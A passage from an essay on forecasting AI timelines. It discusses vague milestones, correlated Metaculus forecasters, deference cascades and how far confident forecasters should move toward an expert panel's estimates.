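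In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Forethought's essay, a reader objected that Ord's own milestones are vague and could happen at different times. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose of estimating how long people have left to prepare. For example, a forecast about replacing 99% of remote jobs might depend on whether the last 1% legally require a human. That is a good reason for a planner to accept vague milestones, but it means nobody can check the forecasts that go into the mixture.

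### Forecasters who share information

Many people agreeing is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Metaculus has about 1,900 forecasters on its question about general AI. If ρ is 0.5, together they are worth about two.

A high correlation seems likely because forecasters read the same articles and watch the same benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. Academic surveys may similarly include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

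Metaculus's forecasters have also moved together. In late October 2025, their median date for the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033, and they gave a 75% chance by June 2045. A year later, their 75% date was almost nine years earlier, which raised the implied chance by the end of 2036 from about 57% to 75%. Progress in 2026 justified some change, but a forecast that can move this far in a year should have wide error bars.

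Another commenter on Ord's essay worries about "deference cascades", in which people adjust their forecasts towards one another's and then treat the resulting agreement as new evidence. To avoid this, the commenter publishes forecasts based mostly on their own judgement.

When forecasters copy one another, a mixture of their forecasts should weight distinct lines of reasoning rather than individual forecasters. Copying also makes forecasters look more united than their evidence warrants, which is a reason for a wider distribution, though it doesn't show whether the true date is earlier or later.

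### Whether a confident forecaster should give way

The commenter who worries about cascades gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Deferring to other experts would move the median slightly later but also raise the chance of very early dates. The commenter has already talked to people with many views, so giving those people extra weight would count some of their opinions twice.

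Ord's rule also applies only if the judges are equally good, and on some questions they probably aren't. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in spring 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half at 80% success. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks in 2030, which implies that task length doubles every 18 to 24 months, while recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. In 2025, the median expert on the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026.

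These misses justify discounting the panel's views on benchmarks. They justify a smaller discount to its views on whether benchmark progress will transform the economy, where optimists have often been wrong. A confident optimist therefore has reason to move partway toward the panel's estimate. For example, someone who puts the chance of transformative AI within the decade at 90%, then gives a quarter of the weight to the panel's 15%, ends up at 71%.

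A confident sceptic's estimate moves by fewer percentage points but by a much larger factor. Someone who starts at 2% and gives a quarter of the weight to the equal mixture's 45% ends up at about 13%. To stay below 5%, the sceptic would have to give that mixture less than 7% of the weight.
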